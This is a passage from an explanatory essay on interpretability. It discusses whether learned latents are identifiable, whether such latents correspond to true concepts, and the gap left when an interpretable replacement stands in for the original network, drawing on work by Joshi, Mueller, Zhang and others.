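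In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reply that success on a test is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. For example, edits to a language model's knowledge can stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of data. They also argue that latents can't have a stable meaning if they aren't identifiable. One run might have separate latents for speech and music, while an equally good run has two latents that each mix speech and music.

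Another run might produce different latents, which is a strong argument against using a single run's latents to draw conclusions about the data. It is a weaker argument against using them to understand that particular network, because its latents can be tested directly. Users can also test an explanation on new data, which may be easier than checking the assumptions behind an identifiability theorem, although no finite set of tests covers every situation the network might face.

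### Equivalent structures and true concepts

Some defenders of identifiability make a stronger claim. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) states that if a model identifies each latent separately, the concepts it discovers are guaranteed to be equivalent to the true latent variables. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues disagree with this framing. In their view, identifiability describes a class of representations that the evidence can't distinguish, and their shared structure. It doesn't show that any of them contains the true concepts, or even that a single true set exists.

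The guarantee in *Beyond the Black Box* can still hold if the data come from the kind of process its theorem assumes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues are more concerned with what we can conclude when the process is unknown. They compare latents to coordinate systems, since Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same points. In our earlier example, the horizontal and vertical coordinates were independent latents with orthogonal effects, and so were the distance and angle. Neither pair is truer, though one may be more useful.

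The class depends on what we can do with the system. A magnetised iron filing can look and weigh the same as an unmagnetised one, and we need a magnet to tell them apart. In a language model, suitable variation in the data serves the same purpose. If sentiment and topic always change together, we can't identify them separately. We would need texts in which one changes without the other.

Some tasks don't need latents that we can interpret individually. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that latents determined up to an affine map are enough for classification. Steering a model towards a concept may need only the right subspace, whereas editing a particular piece of knowledge requires individual latents. Researchers don't always limit their claims to what their methods support. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, roughly half could be read as going further. For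 example, researchers might write that a network "encodes" a concept when a probe had found only a correlation.

### Explaining the replacement instead of the original

If we make a network interpretable by restricting its parameters, the explanation might apply only to the restricted network and not to the one it replaces. How much this matters depends on the purpose. A geneticist studying mutations wants to understand tumours rather than a particular network, so the restricted model only has to fit well enough. (The non-negative autoencoders had higher errors than NMF.) But someone investigating the decisions of a network already in use needs to understand that network. Even a replacement with the same outputs might not help, because two networks can compute the same function with very different hidden layers.

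Zhang and colleagues make it possible to measure the problem. Their classifier averages the last convolutional layer's activations over the image, multiplies them by weights $w$ and adds a bias $b$ to obtain a score for a class. If a factorisation approximates the average activations as $sP$, where $s$ contains the strengths of the concepts and $P$ their directions, and leaves a remainder $u$, the score is

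$$sPw+uw+b.$$

The concepts explain $sPw$, with the same weights $Pw$ for every image. They don't explain $uw$, so if $uw$ is large, even easily understood concepts can miss the reason for a decision.

Zhang and colleagues point out that we could drop the remainder and use the approximate model itself as the classifier. The explanation of this new model would be exact by construction. With at least 30 concepts, the replacement reduced accuracy by 2% to 5% for PCA and NMF. However, they fitted a separate factorisation for each class and considered only the five leading classes as candidates, so a single replacement for the whole classifier could reduce accuracy more.

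*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats poor fit and ambiguity as separate failures. A restriction can make an explanation unique but inaccurate, so we need to check fit as well as uniqueness.

Moran and Aragam raise a similar objection to explaining an unrestricted network after training, because the explanation may not reflect what the network computes either. They prefer to build an interpretable model from the start. If people use that model, the objection about replacements no longer applies. But if they keep the unrestricted network because it is more accurate, they still have to explain $uw$, which may be the source of the extra accuracy.
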